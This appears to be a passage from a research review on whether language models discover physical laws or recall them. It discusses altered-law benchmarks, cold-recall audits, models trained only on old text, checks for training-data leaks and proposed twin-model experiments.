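In Decay World, the models almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often calculated the size of the change from real physics. For example, suppose an orbit's radius and period both shrink at the Decay World rate. After ten seconds, each should be at about 90% of its starting value. In real physics, the period varies as the radius to the power 1.5, so a model that used that relation would put the period at 86%. The period falls in both answers, so the error can be detected only from the size of the change.

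This looks like the model falling back on its prior when it has to calculate, but it did not happen in every world. In the F = mv world, none of the 45 quantitative predictions combined the right direction with a ratio from real physics, and 14 of the 15 runs passed the whole prediction stage.

The pass rate of 6 in 15 for that world therefore understates how much physics the models got right. GPT-5.5 stated, rewrote and applied the rules correctly in all five runs, but failed three of them because it organised the rules badly. Without the requirement on organisation, nine of the 15 runs would have passed.

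Gemini's results are harder to explain. Zhang reports that it reverted to the real law, F = ma, in four of its five runs. Three of those four still passed every prediction, although rules based on F = ma should not have. Perhaps the real law appeared in only one or two of the rules. The marking was also strict, since a run failed the first stage if it used a forbidden word such as "acceleration", even to say that the concept did not apply.

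The first two worlds also resemble physics that a model could have memorised. Physics courses teach that an object pushed through a very thick fluid moves at a speed proportional to the force, and they describe Aristotle's mechanics as the theory that Galileo and Newton overturned. Decay World is the least familiar of the three, and no run passed it, but unfamiliarity may not be the only reason, because it also spans mechanics, heat, rotation and orbits.

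### Asking for the formula before showing any data

All of these tests assume that the model knows the original law. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks this assumption. Its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, contains 118 problems from current research in six fields, including physics, ecology and the social sciences. Each problem comes with real data and the formulas that scientists have published for it.

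The check, which they call a cold-recall audit, works as follows:

1. The model receives the name, unit and description of the quantity to predict, and the same details for the inputs, with their typical ranges. It gets no data.
2. It writes the standard formula from memory, five times.
3. GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer has the same structure as the published formula that fits the data best. The values of fitted constants don't matter, but exponents and the number of terms do.
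4. If at least three of the five answers match, the model has recalled the formula.

Of the 118 problems, all fourteen models recalled the formula for 11, some but not all recalled it for 61, and none recalled it for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas (44%), GPT-6 recalled 34%, and GPT-4o-mini recalled the fewest (15%).

The audit measures higher recall rates for more familiar equations. Huang and colleagues ran it with ten OpenAI models on AI Feynman, an older collection of textbook equations, and the average recall rate was 59%. The same models averaged 28% on SciLaws-Bench.

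Failure to recall a formula is weaker evidence than successful recall. The prompt asks for the most commonly cited formula, but the judge compares the answer with the best-fitting one, so a model that knows both could give the first and be marked wrong. When the researchers accepted any published formula with an R² of at least 0.9, average recall rose by only half a percentage point. This suggests the problem is small, though a popular formula that fits less well than that would still count as a miss, and a model might remember a formula only after seeing data that resemble it.

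### What familiarity is worth

The benchmark gives the models real data and tests whether they can find a formula that predicts better than the published ones. In the altered version, called SciLaws-Parallel, the models experiment on a simulator that follows a new law.

To create each new law, several AI agents proposed changes to a published formula, and a judge chose one that was simple and physically plausible. One change added a term to a formula for earthquake shaking to account for the energy rock absorbs as the waves travel. Huang and colleagues fitted the new law's constants to the real data and gave the simulator noise resembling the scatter in those data. The models started with no observations. They could call the simulator up to ten times, with many measurements per call, and use Python to fit curves.

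GPT-5.4-mini graded the submitted formulas by structure. A formula earned 0.5 if it contained the published part of the law and 1 if it contained the whole law, including anything new. The table compares averages over the fourteen models for the problems at the two extremes of the audit.

| Result | Formula recalled by all models (11 problems) | Formula recalled by none (46 problems) |
|---|---|---|
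| Real data: about as good as the best published formula | 49% | 16% |
| Real data: better than the best published formula | 12% | 36% |
| Altered law: published part recovered | 92% | 61% |
| Altered law: recovered in full | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Familiarity was clearly associated with finding the old part of an altered law, but not with finding the new part. In the extreme case of the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, all fourteen models recovered the published form but none recovered the full altered law. A test that gave credit for the familiar part alone would have counted all fourteen as successes.

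No model could write these formulas from memory, yet 61% of runs (last column) arrived at the published part after experimenting. The models may have inferred it, or recognised it once they had numbers. The comparison is slightly loose because the audit and the altered law do not always use the same formula. The audit uses the one with the best fit, and the altered law starts from the one whose errors show the least systematic pattern.

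Recall could still affect discovery despite the constant 12–13%. The first group has only 11 problems, so each accounts for nine percentage points and a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. Two opposite effects could also cancel out. Among runs that found the published part, about 13–14% went on to find the whole law when every model knew the formula, compared with 20–21% when none did. Perhaps a familiar formula encourages models to stop looking. Or perhaps only the stronger models find the published part of an unfamiliar law, and they are also better at finding the rest.

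On the real data, models beat the published formula three times as often when none of them had recalled it. They may settle for a formula they remember, but the most famous formulas may also have become famous because they are hard to improve.

### GPT-6 and the laws that no model recalled

Results differed widely between models. GPT-4o-mini never recovered a full altered law. GPT-6 did so for 42% of all problems and for 39% (about 18) of the 46 problems whose formula no model had recalled.

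Better recall does not explain GPT-6's lead. It recalled about as many formulas as its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (34% against 35%), but its average grade for structure was 72%, against 58% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled considerably more formulas than either but averaged 59% for structure. OpenAI has released newer versions of GPT-6 since the test, so 42% may not be the current limit.

Of the tests in this section, this is the best evidence that a language model can work out structure it did not simply recall. It does not prove in-context inference in the strict sense, because AI agents proposed the new terms and the judge preferred plausible ones. A model trained on similar text might think of the same terms and then need the data only to choose among them. Energy loss in rock, for example, is a familiar idea in the study of earthquakes. Using implausible terms would make the test harder,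 though perhaps less useful, since scientists also start from what is plausible.

The grading adds some uncertainty. The judge gave the same structure grade as a panel of five experts in two-thirds of sampled cases, and was within one grade in 98.5%. That is about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But a full recovery requires the top grade, so a one-grade difference can decide whether a run counts as one.

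Here too, predictive accuracy would have been a poor measure of whether a model had recovered the law's structure. Across problems, GPT-6's fit to the real data was almost unrelated to its success on the altered version (correlation 0.06). On atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements, GPT-5.5 beat the best published formula but recovered only the general trend of the altered law.

### What activations could add

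These benchmarks evaluate models by what they write and which experiments they choose. That shows whether a model reached the altered law, but not how. A model could search through remembered families of formulas, or build up a relation from the numbers and name it afterwards. When the model has a code tool, Python finds the constants and the model mainly suggests which formulas to try.

Looking inside would be most informative with an altered law, where, as with the altered spring, a remembered energy formula and an inferred one give different values. Take a unit mass attracted to a fixed centre by a force of 1/r^1.5. Its conserved energy is v²/2 − 2/√r, while the textbook formula for an inverse-square force gives v²/2 − 1/r. If the mass falls from rest at a distance of 4 to a distance of 1, the two behave differently:

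| Quantity | At r = 4, at rest | At r = 1, with v²/2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy under the altered law | −1 | −1 |
| Energy by the textbook formula | −0.25 | 0 |

Researchers could track the textbook energy and its counterpart under the altered law as the model gathers data, then overwrite each one to see which changes the forecast. If the model gave the altered law in its written answer but overwriting the textbook energy still changed its forecasts, that would suggest that both the remembered law and the inferred one were influencing them.

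The model in the experiment would have to predict motion, since a model that only submits formulas may not need to represent energy. Researchers would also need to be able to read the activations of the model being tested. One suitable model, Qwen3-235B, has existed since 2025. Its weights can be downloaded, and it recovered 82% of NewtonBench's easy laws when they were presented alone.

### Published laws are no longer secret

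An altered law rules out recall only if it wasn't in the model's training data. Zheng and colleagues released NewtonBench's code and data, including the altered laws, in 2025, and Zhang published the prompts, responses and verdicts from the parallel worlds. A model trained on text collected after those releases could recall a benchmark's altered exponent for gravity. A newer model's higher score could then come from either better discovery or recall.

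Wiemann and colleagues anticipated this and kept 11 of their 22 worlds private. Generating new laws for every test would also work, if someone checked that each was solvable and physically sensible. With either precaution, the model still has the ordinary physics it learned in training, and altered laws are built mostly from that physics.

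## Controlling what the model has read

To control for physics learned in training, researchers can train a model only on text that predates a law's discovery, search the training text for the law, or try to remove the law from a trained model.

Telling a modern model to forget later physics, for example by asking it to answer as a physicist of 1900, does not work well. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly relevant to the question. A model might avoid the word "relativity" and still choose assumptions that draw on the theory.

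Convincing period language doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.8 for date fidelity, compared with 87.7 for the conversational version of talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931.

### The Einstein Test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence that he called the Einstein Test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, on its own. The test requires a cutoff model, which is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date.

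A more detailed version keeps the choice of discovery from the developers until they have submitted their system:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The system may train on this and nothing else.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, without hinting at which facts later turned out to matter.
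4. The system can request experimental results. The experts supply any data that existed or that scientists of the time could have collected.
5. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or goes beyond it.

The third step is harder than it sounds. For special relativity, the testers might ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. That would give away part of the answer, because the theory predicts time dilation and nobody had measured it in 1905.

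Old texts also contain precursors of the later theory. The formula for time in special relativity is

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where t and x are the time and place of an event for one observer, t′ is its time for another observer moving at speed v, and c is the speed of light. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Poincaré and others already used t′ but regarded it as fictitious. Einstein's radical step was to treat it as real time. A model trained on text up to 1905 could therefore produce the formula by recall, and judges would have to grade the interpretation separately.

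A model with a 1911 cutoff would have a head start on general relativity too. Special relativity was six years old by then, and Einstein had proposed in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity. Mathematicians had worked out much of the geometry of curved spaces the theory needs. Many of the key papers were in German, so a model trained only on English might have read little more than summaries of them.

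The model would lack data showing that a new theory was needed. Zahavy notes that experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The only known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. Zahavy argues that finding patterns in data could not have led to general relativity, and that language models are structurally unable to invent the axioms it required. But they might derive the theory if someone supplied those axioms.

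Zahavy's claim about language models rests on argument rather than experiment. But the point about data shows that the Einstein Test measures something different from the spring and altered-law tests. Those tests measure whether a model can infer a structure from data that the known law does not fit. General relativity required Einstein to replace a law that fitted almost everything, so a model could be good at inference from data and still fail the Einstein Test. The help given in the prompt also changes what the test measures. If the prompt states that acceleration mimics gravity, it supplies the idea that was hardest to find, and the model only has to work out the consequences.

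### Models that stop at a date

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has about 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. *GPT-1905*, which Hla wrote under the name mhla, describes a sibling model trained on about 40 billion tokens, with a cutoff just before Einstein published special relativity. According to the model card, GPT-1905's training covered Lorentz's theory of the electron and Planck's first work on radiation, but not special relativity or the photon. The two theories it covered are precursors of the two it didn't, so if GPT-1905 proposed that light comes in packets of energy, it would be extending an idea of Planck's from its training text.

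In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-1900, their own cutoff model TypewriterLM, and other models. The table shows each model's accuracy on the easy and hard halves of ARC, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science on which guessing gives about 25%. It also shows how often each model's instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to answer questions, could recall a historical event from before its cutoff.

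| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Easy science | Hard science | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | Not tested |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so a failure to derive relativity would show nothing about the limits of inference.

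A success by GPT-1900 would be suspect because modern physics could have entered the model after pretraining. Luo and colleagues note that its instruction tuning used answers that a modern language model had written freely. Before crediting the tuned model with a discovery, researchers would have to search those answers for it. The untuned base model avoids this problem but is harder to question.

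### talkie and its modern twin

The strongest model in the table with an early cutoff is talkie. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text. Comparing the two comes closer to a controlled experiment than comparing talkie with an unrelated modern model.

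The twin did better than talkie on standard tests on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to test them on number sequences.

Levine and colleagues also gave pairs of old-text and modern models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the old-text models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were one-liners or small changes to the examples. One prompt contained a function that shifts every letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

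The origin of this result is clearer than in most tests of language models. Text from before 1931 contains no Python, so talkie must have picked up the notation from the prompt. But the idea of undoing a cipher by shifting letters back is much older than 1931, so talkie could have learned it in training.

Levine and colleagues raise Hassabis's question about general relativity but report no test of it. Talkie could not provide one, because general relativity was already 15 years old by 1930. A fair test of talkie would need a later discovery, such as nuclear fission in 1938.

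Tuning can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues built talkie's first question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and similar books, but later stages used Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this shapes talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways; an earlier version spoke in numbered lists after tuning.

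TypewriterLM has the strictest safeguard. Each answer in its tuning data may use only words from a particular passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". This makes it much harder for modern physics to enter through the answers, but the safeguard does not cover the questions, some of which a modern model wrote.

### Checking a cutoff

A date on a training set is only a claim, and researchers check it by testing the model. One check uses surprisal, which measures how improbable a text is to the model:

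surprisal per byte = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes

Luo and colleagues measured surprisal on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated from 1700 to 2025. For the base version of TypewriterLM, the average rose from 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff to 1.60 for later ones. Over a 100-byte description, the difference is about 37 bits, which makes the text roughly 100 billion times less probable. Surprisal also rose for GPT-1900 and talkie around their own cutoffs, but it stayed fairly flat for a modern Llama model over the same period.

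Some of this rise may come from vocabulary, because descriptions of recent events use recent words, which would raise surprisal for a model trained on old text even if it had learned about the events. Surprisal is also an average, so it can rise steeply while a few leaked facts go undetected.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff shows knowledge, while one about a later event suggests a leak. When an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, the tuned TypewriterLM correctly answered 6.2% of the questions about earlier events and 0.1% of those about later ones. When only a correct detail was required, it answered 20.3% and 0.6%.

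These leak rates are small, but the model also failed to recall most of what it was supposed to know. If it recalls leaked events as easily as legitimate ones, its recall rates of 0.6% for later events and 20.3% for earlier ones imply that about 3% of the later events were in its training text. The same calculation for talkie, with rates of 0.9% and 53.3%, gives just under 2%. Leaked events probably appear in fewer documents, which would make the true share higher, while lucky guesses would make it lower. TimeCapsuleLLM, the weakest model, answered no questions about either period correctly under the strict standard, so its zero score on later events doesn't show that its training text was free of them.

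Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to series of government publications that began long before 1913. The library catalogue dated each volume by the year its series started, so the filter let later volumes through. TypewriterLM had learned from these volumes that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version of the model had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

This kind of leak is especially worrying for physics because physicists publish in journals, which are also series. A filter that dated every issue of the *Physical Review* to 1893, the year the journal began, would let decades of quantum mechanics into a model with a 1913 cutoff.

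Some later text also got past talkie's filter, which looked for anachronistic phrases. An earlier version had learned about Roosevelt's New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Documents about the war might also mention nuclear weapons, so fission would be a risky discovery to test talkie on after all.

### Books without dates

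*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a 983-million-parameter model trained on 12,262 books in classical Chinese, selected as having been written before 1840. Controlling what the model read was harder here because the source collections give no publication dates, and many of their files mix old text with notes by twentieth-century editors.

At first, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus contained very little from after 1644, apart from scattered modern material. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, its most probable next character was the first character of the next reign name, which came into use in 1851.

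For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model classify most of the books from their titles, categories and opening lines, and then deleted paragraphs containing names that revealed a later date. The character from the 1851 reign name fell from first place to 203rd. But a search for markers that the cleaning rules had not used found more later material, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic and at least four whole books that may date from after 1840.

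To check the model itself, Liu measured surprisal on official annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals cover 1645 to 1911 year by year in much the same style, which reduces the vocabulary problem. Liu divided the surprisal by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, to allow for passages that are hard for any model. The ratio rose 38%, from 0.96 for events up to 1820 to 1.33 for events after 1840. For other modern models, the increase was close to zero.

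To test what the rise means, Liu then trained two smaller models that differed only in whether their training text included an extra 34 million characters, about 2.7% of the corpus. The extra text was mostly court records of later reigns. The models stayed within 2% of each other for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged from the 1820s, when the extra records begin. Adding the records cut the rise from 33% to 16%.

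Surprisal therefore responds to what a model was trained on about a period, but it does not establish a precise cutoff, because models trained on other collections of old text also produced rising curves. One of them had even been trained on the annals used in the test. None of Liu's probes detected the late material still in the final corpus.

A recall test can miss a leak if it asks about the wrong kind of fact. Liu tested whether models could match historical people with their courtesy names, the formal second names of educated Chinese. The main model's accuracy fell from 82% for people who died before 1800 to 35% for people born in 1840 or later, which suggests a cutoff. But the two smaller models both scored 34% on the later group, although one had read the extra records. Those records seldom mention courtesy names.

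Before a physics test, researchers would need to check whether the model has already learned the physics being tested. For relativity, they could compare the probabilities it gives to "a moving clock runs slow" and "a moving clock runs fast", in many wordings. They could also ask for the formula without supplying data, as in the cold-recall audit. They would have to exclude any model that already favoured the right answers.

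### Why failures are hard to interpret

A model may succeed because the answer leaked into its training text, or fail only because it is too weak. Reducing both problems at once is hard, because the easiest way to strengthen a model is to train it on more text, and a larger corpus is harder to clean.

Old text is also scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By comparison, Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion. Much of the old text is of poor quality because software transcribed it from scanned pages. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on conventional transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern transcription systems make fewer errors, but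 the team found that they sometimes insert modern facts into old documents, which can cause leaks.

Transcription errors may be worse for physics than for prose. A reader can usually guess a word with a wrong letter, but a 3 misread as an 8 in a table of measurements still looks like a plausible number. Equations with superscripts and fractions are even harder to transcribe.

Unfamiliar wording explains some of the weakness. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, in the style of an earlier century. GPT-1900's accuracy rose from 32% to 36%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. The gap narrowed but remained large, so a physics test should use period language, though this is unlikely to close the gap.

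A test of discovery also needs a positive control, meaning a task of similar difficulty that does not require a new idea. For example, researchers could ask a model with a 1905 cutoff, which has read Newton's laws, to calculate the orbit of an imaginary planet. If it can't apply physics it has read, its failure to invent new physics is uninformative. That failure would be much more informative if the model could do such calculations reliably but still always assumed absolute time.

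Researchers can also keep strong modern models and test them on problems from after their training cutoffs. *InquiTree* (2026) tests AI agents on 30 research papers and compares their results on papers published before and after each model's cutoff. The agents did worse on the later papers. This approach avoids the weakness of old-text models, but publication dates are only an approximate guide to what a model has read. With so few papers, the agents may have done worse because the later ones happened to be harder. The approach also cannot help with springs, because mechanics predates every cutoff.

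### Searching the training text

When a training corpus is public, researchers can search it for the law directly. Infini-gram is a search index that can count how often an exact phrase of any length appears across trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace uses this kind of index to match passages in the output of OLMo, a language model with public training data, to its training documents. Song and colleagues found energy signals in Qwen3, but its training text is private, so nobody outside the company can search it this way.

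Searching the training data for the law of an ordinary spring would only confirm that it is there, as everyone expects. The search is more useful for an invented law. If the force grows as the 1.7th power of the distance, researchers could search for that exponent near words such as "spring" and "force". A match would be strong evidence of contamination, but finding none would be weaker evidence of novelty, because a text could express the same law in another notation or language, or in code. Searching for worked problems is harder still, since two problems can have the same solution and no phrase in common.

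Influence estimates can find relevant documents even when the wording differs. They approximate how much a model's answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more in training:

influence ≈ g_answer · H⁻¹ g_document

Each g is a gradient, a list of how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on the answer or on the document. The matrix H describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. The result is large and positive if learning from the document also makes the answer more likely. A language model has billions of weights, so H has billions of rows and columns and researchers have to approximate it. They also usually score only a sample of the training documents.

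The documents with the highest scores may suggest how the model reached its answer. If they contain the answer, recall is likely. If they show how to solve similar problems with different numbers, the model has probably learned a method. This distinction is of limited help for a spring, because a method for calculating a spring's motion is also textbook physics.

Low influence scores are hard to interpret when many documents repeat the same material. If a thousand textbooks explain the energy of a spring, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, but leaving out all of them might change a great deal. An influence estimate for a single document can't measure their combined effect.

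The same method could trace an internal signal to its source. Researchers could apply it to the error of an energy probe instead of the model's answer, and estimate which documents made energy easier to read from the activations. If mechanics textbooks ranked far above other mathematical text of similar length and difficulty, that would be direct evidence about where the signal came from. No one seems to have published an example of this for a physical quantity.

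### Removing a law and asking for it back

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a test for models whose training data included the answer. Researchers choose a known result and try to remove it from the trained model, along with related knowledge that could lead back to it, using a set of methods called unlearning. The model then has to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. Researchers check its answer with a proof checker or a hidden set of tests.

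The main advantage of this approach is that it can use a strong modern model. The model's knowledge of mathematics would stay largely intact, so a failure would be less likely to reflect general weakness. Mathematics also suits the test better than physics, because a proof checker can verify a derivation, whereas a physical law needs measurements to support it.

It is hard to know whether the removal worked. An unlearned model may stop stating a fact but still keep it in its weights, where the right prompt can recover it. The axioms in the test could be such a prompt, because they tend to appear next to the result in textbooks. The model would then seem to derive the law when it was recalling it. *Unlearning as Ablation* counts a success only if nothing has leaked, and treats better unlearning as a way to make the test stricter. But this requires an audit to detect leftover knowledge, and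 the audit may miss some.

Removing more knowledge creates the opposite problem. Energy appears in chemistry, engineering, biology and discussions of diet. Deleting all of that material would damage the model's understanding of many other things, but keeping it would give the model many ways to recover the concept. The formula for potential energy is also little more than a square, and a model couldn't be expected to do physics with squaring removed.

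Researchers could check whether unlearning worked by retraining the model on a few sentences about energy and measuring how quickly its old knowledge returns. If it learns much faster than a similar model that never read about energy, some of the knowledge was probably still there. Researchers could also use probes to look for remaining knowledge, but probes can read simple functions of the input even from an untrained network, so they need the same comparison. Both checks require a model that never learned the law, and anyone who had such a model could run the discovery test on it directly.

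### The same energy analysis on twin models

Such a comparison would address whether the energy signals in Qwen3 depend on physics text, which Song and colleagues left open. Researchers would train two language models from scratch, differing only in whether the training data includes physics text, and run the same energy analysis on both.

The existing twins cannot show whether a model discovered mechanics or memorised it, because talkie and its modern twin were both trained on mechanics. Text from before 1931 is full of springs, pendulums and conservation of energy. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM have the same problem. Lüshi-1840 may have been trained on almost no mechanics, since its books are in classical Chinese and physicists formulated the general law of energy conservation only in the 1840s. But it is a small model built for literary text and would probably be poor at continuing a list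 of measurements. To test a model on springs, researchers need to filter its training text by subject instead of by date.

The filter would have to remove textbooks, worked problems, simulation code and data from oscillating systems. Other text would replace them so that both models trained on the same number of tokens. The researchers could then proceed as follows:

1. Ask both models for the energy of a spring without giving data, to check that only one of them knows the formula.
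2. Compare their forecasts on new springs. If the model without physics forecasts worse, compare the two at history lengths where they are equally accurate.
3. Fit energy probes to both, test them on new trajectories, and compare the results with probes for squared coordinates and with randomised copies of each model.
4. Overwrite the energy signal in each model and calculate the energy of the forecast motion, to see whether it changes as mechanics predicts.

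The third step could come out in several ways:

| Model with physics text | Model without it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear energy signal | Equally clear signal | The signal does not depend on physics text |
| Clear energy signal | Weak or no signal | Physics text helped to create the signal |
| No better than the controls | No better than the controls | Chance or squared coordinates could explain the earlier correlations |

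An equally clear signal in both models would show that physics books are not necessary to produce it, but the second model could still have recognised a sine wave from trigonometry. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with the altered spring, whose motion is not a sine wave. It would be much stronger evidence of in-context inference if the second model's signal matched the altered energy formula and changing the signal changed the forecast correctly.

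A weaker energy signal in the second model would need a further control. Physics texts are full of numbers and algebra, so removing them might make a model worse at handling any numerical sequence. A third model could be trained with the physics texts included but an equal amount of other quantitative text, such as accounting and economics, removed. If its energy signal stayed strong, the second model's weaker signal would be due to the missing physics rather than to less training on numbers in general.

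In Liu's comparison, adding a small set of court records changed the model's surprisal only in the decades those records covered. Researchers could likewise return physics text to the corpus in stages and check whether the energy signal grows while signals for unrelated quantities stay the same. They would also need to repeat each training run from different random starts, because two models trained on identical text can differ by chance.

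The computing required depends mainly on how large a model must be to forecast a spring at all. Liu trained each of the smaller models, with only 294 million parameters, in about four hours on a single high-end chip. Liu, Boullé and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 forecast simple systems well, but it had 13 billion parameters. It is unclear how much smaller a text-trained model could be and still do the task.

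There seems to be no published interpretability study of talkie and its twin either, although the weights of both are on talkie's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Comparing the two would be a good pilot study. Both were trained on text about mechanics, so any difference between their energy signals would have to come from something else, such as transcription errors, writing style or the amount of computer code. A later experiment could claim an effect of physics text only if the energy signals of its twins differed by more than those of this pair.
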